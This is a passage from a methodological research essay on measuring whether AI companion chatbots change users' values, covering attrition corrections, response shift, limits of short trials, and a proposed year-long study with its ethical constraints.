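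Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which tries to estimate this kind of bias. Its first step predicts each person's chance of returning from what the first survey recorded. The second adds a term called the inverse Mills ratio to the equation for the outcome:

inverse Mills ratio = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here z is the person's score for likelihood of returning, Φ(z) is the predicted probability that they return, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The ratio is about 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance of returning and 1.40 for someone with a 20% chance. The idea is that a person who returned despite a low predicted probability probably had some unmeasured reason to do so, such as being unusually conscientious or having a lot of free time. If people with high ratios also tend to have unusual outcomes, the model attributes the pattern to those unmeasured reasons and adjusts for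 it.

The method assumes that the unmeasured influences on returning and on the outcome jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. To work well, it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but has no separate effect on the outcome. The best candidate in this study is the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific, which was the strongest predictor of returning. But people who fill in thousands of surveys may well spend more time at home, which could affect the outcome separately.

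The results give some reason to worry about this. In the equation for in-person contact, the ratio had a coefficient of 0.18, so people who seemed unlikely to return saw others more. This might be the bias that the correction is meant to remove, or it might mean that frequent survey-takers see fewer people, in which case the assumption fails. In the equations for well-being, the coefficient was close to zero, so the correction made little difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't eliminate bias from things they did not observe.

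The deactivation experiment lost far fewer people, but its main analysis also relies on an assumption about them. It assumes that people who dropped out would have answered like those who stayed and had the same earlier answers and other recorded characteristics. That assumption fails if the change under study makes people leave.

Researchers sometimes exclude people whom a study of stepwise acceptance would need. Shi and colleagues excluded 101 people from the month-long ChatGPT trial for using the chatbot too little. That is reasonable in a study of regular use, but it may have removed people who refused a step by trying to confide in the chatbot and then deciding against it.

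### The same score with a different meaning

Even people who answer every survey may come to understand the questions differently. Health researchers call this response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard's team suspected that the participants' standard for what counts as dogmatic had changed.

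Suppose Maya rates "I feel close to others" at 4 out of 5 in January and again in December. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* distinguishes changes in a person's standards, values and concepts, any of which could have occurred even though her scores are identical. Her standard may have dropped, so that a friendly message once a week is now enough for her to feel close, whereas she used to expect a friend to notice that she sounded tired. She may now count the chatbot among the "others". Or closeness may matter less to her, so that she no longer thinks of a neglected friendship when she answers.

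Researchers who test medical treatments usually want to detect response shift so that they can correct for it. But researchers who study value change want to measure shifts in priorities, which such a correction could remove.

The usual way to detect a changed standard is a "then-test". In December, straight after rating her present closeness, Maya would rate how close she had been in January, as she sees it now. If her standard has dropped, she might give January a 5:

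change from the original ratings = 4 − 4 = 0

change from the then-test = 4 − 5 = −1

estimated response shift = 5 − 4 = +1

The then-test would reveal a loss that the original ratings had hidden. But suppose her standard is the same and she now counts the chatbot as company. Looking back, she might give January a 3 because she didn't have the chatbot then. The then-test would show a one-point gain, though she is no closer to any person than before. It applies her December understanding of closeness to the whole year, and whether that understanding should count is part of the dispute. Asking her whom she had in mind would make this mistake easier to catch.

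The then-test also depends on memory. In *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of people who had knee ligament surgery, the researchers acknowledge that their estimates probably mix changed standards with recall errors, and that no valid method can separate the two. They counted only differences of at least 10 points on a 100-point scale as meaningful. A similar threshold would exclude many of the shifts found in the chatbot trials, such as the 5.8-point rise in intentions to seek AI companionship.

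Other methods rely less on memory. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes one that looks for changes in how people rank the importance of different areas of life, and another that checks whether their answers across at least three surveys drift from a model's predictions. Interviews can also help. *Response shifting* reviews 14 qualitative health studies, all of which inferred some response shift, for instance because patients had started to compare themselves with people in poorer health. A companion user might similarly start comparing friends with a chatbot that always replies.

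### Why four weeks cannot simply become years

The trials lasted between two and five weeks, and the Character.AI panel lasted about a year. Multiplying a small monthly change to estimate a longer-term effect can be misleading, as the British trial of warm and cold chatbots shows.

Four weeks of data from a single experiment can't show when two of the trends it measured would have stopped. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by 1.92 points a week. At that rate it would rise by about 100 points in a year, which is impossible on a 100-point scale where people already averaged more than 40. Warm chatbots began with an 11-point advantage in engagement over cold ones, but this shrank by about 0.36 points per session. At that rate the cold chatbots would lead by more than 80 points after a year of weekday sessions. A third effect levelled off during the experiment. Warm chatbots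 scored 14.5 points higher than cold ones on how much people saw them as a friend rather than a tool, and this gap had formed by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same.

Short studies can also miss changes that come late. At the end of the two-week break, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in how competent participants felt or how free they felt to make their own choices. Two weeks later, participants who had taken the long break scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both, though the result for freedom was borderline. Values could change even more slowly. A user's friends might put up with unanswered messages for a year before they stop inviting her, and she might only then start telling herself that she never needed them much.

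Over longer periods, the chatbot changes as well. Zhang and colleagues had no access to records of Character.AI's updates, so they couldn't tell whether a user had changed after a year with the same product or in response to an updated one. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by running one model throughout, but this meant using a model far smaller than the best commercial ones. A study that kept the same model for three years would also end up testing one that hardly anyone still used.

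### A study that could answer the question

Researchers would start with several thousand adults who don't yet use AI for company or emotional support. They should recruit well beyond universities, because Yan found that student samples were especially common in this field, and students' values may change a good deal over a year anyway. For a year, the researchers would randomly offer each person a companion chatbot, the same model limited to practical tasks, or the practical model plus a regular call with a volunteer. The third group would help show whether any new confidant has the same effects as a companion chatbot.

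Before they started using a companion, participants would read short descriptions of how they might be living in a year. One might read: "You tell the chatbot about most of your problems first. You see your closest friends once a month, and you are content with this." Participants would say whether they would approve of becoming like that, the most change they would accept, and why. Some descriptions should cover changes most people would welcome, such as becoming more open with a partner, so that the questions don't reveal what the researchers fear. Setting a limit may also make people stick to it, so a random quarter of participants would skip these questions. If that quarter changed more than the others, the questions had an effect.

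Every month, participants would rank what matters to them, including friendship, work and being known well by someone, and report what they believe about the chatbot and their friends. The researchers would measure behaviour by counting calls and messages, with permission. They would also ask a friend, whom the participant had named at the start, about the participant's behaviour. They could offer real choices, such as one between a paid dinner with a friend and a smaller sum in cash. Participants could also send a short report after any unusually personal conversation, to help the researchers catch sudden changes.

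Halfway through the study, a randomly chosen half of the companion users would see a chart of how much they had changed since the start, alongside any limit they had set. The rest would see only the latest month. If those who saw the full chart cut back while the rest carried on, that would show that the second group's acceptance of the change had depended on not seeing the total.

At the end of the year, half of the companion users would take a four-week break before giving their final judgement, and the other half would give theirs while still using the companion. The break should last long enough for people to get past the first days of missing the companion and to see friends again. Participants would first judge how they live now without seeing their earlier answers, then read those answers and say which judgement they now stand by. Afterwards everyone could go back to the companion,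 and the researchers would record who did.

Some patterns would be fairly easy to interpret. If people initially rejected the state they later ended up in, but approve of it even after a break from the companion, still rank friendship as high as before, and can explain what they had misjudged, they have probably learned something. If they approve while they have the companion but not after four weeks without it, their approval depended on continued use. The pattern would be harder to interpret if people approved after the break but ranked friendship much lower than before. The study would have found a change in values, but whether users' approval justifies that change would still be a philosophical question.

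People who quit using the chatbot would stay in the study, since those who quit because they disliked how it was affecting them would give some of the most informative answers. Researchers would pay participants for surveys whether or not they still used the chatbot, and would keep a phone number and a second contact for each person so that staying in touch didn't depend on one recruitment site.

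The usefulness of the results would depend largely on retention. Suppose 2,000 companion users set a limit and 10% of them exceed it. If the study lost people at the same rate as the Character.AI panel, about 74 of those 200 would remain, and the estimated share who approve of the change would have a margin of error of around 11 percentage points. With 90% retention, roughly what Kirk and colleagues achieved over four weeks, the margin would be 7 points. Comparing those who took a break with those who didn't would split the remaining people in half.

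### Ethical and practical limits

In a year-long study, researchers would give people a companion that might make them lonelier, for far longer than in any trial so far, and then take it away from half of them. Users have grieved when companies changed or withdrew their companions, so taking it away could also do harm. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button in every conversation for reporting harm, weekly educational resources and a long debriefing at the end. Participants used the button only to report technical problems. A year-long study would need more safeguards, including regular checks by a clinician and a rule for stopping early. An ethics committee would probably also exclude people in crisis, who may be most at risk.

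Consent is a separate problem. Suppose that in October a participant is well past the limit she set in January and wants to carry on. Researchers are normally expected to follow a participant's present wishes, and it would be hard to defend cutting her off because of an old questionnaire. But if they say nothing, they are watching her enter a state she told them she didn't want. They could ask all participants at the start whether they would want a warning, but warnings would change the process under study.

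The researchers also could not stop the other groups from finding a companion elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues point out that as the number of people who don't use AI shrinks, experiments on people starting to use it will become harder to run. Some companion users would also refuse to take the break, even if they had agreed to it a year earlier. The researchers should then analyse each person as part of their assigned group, and count refusal as an outcome.

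Participants' initial judgement may be the weakest part of the design. People who have never had a companion may imagine it inaccurately and refuse a life they would not have objected to if they had understood it. The researchers could let a random group try the chatbot for a week before setting their limits. If those people set much higher limits than the others, much of the initial refusal came from not knowing what a companion is like, though a week of use might already have begun to change what they want.
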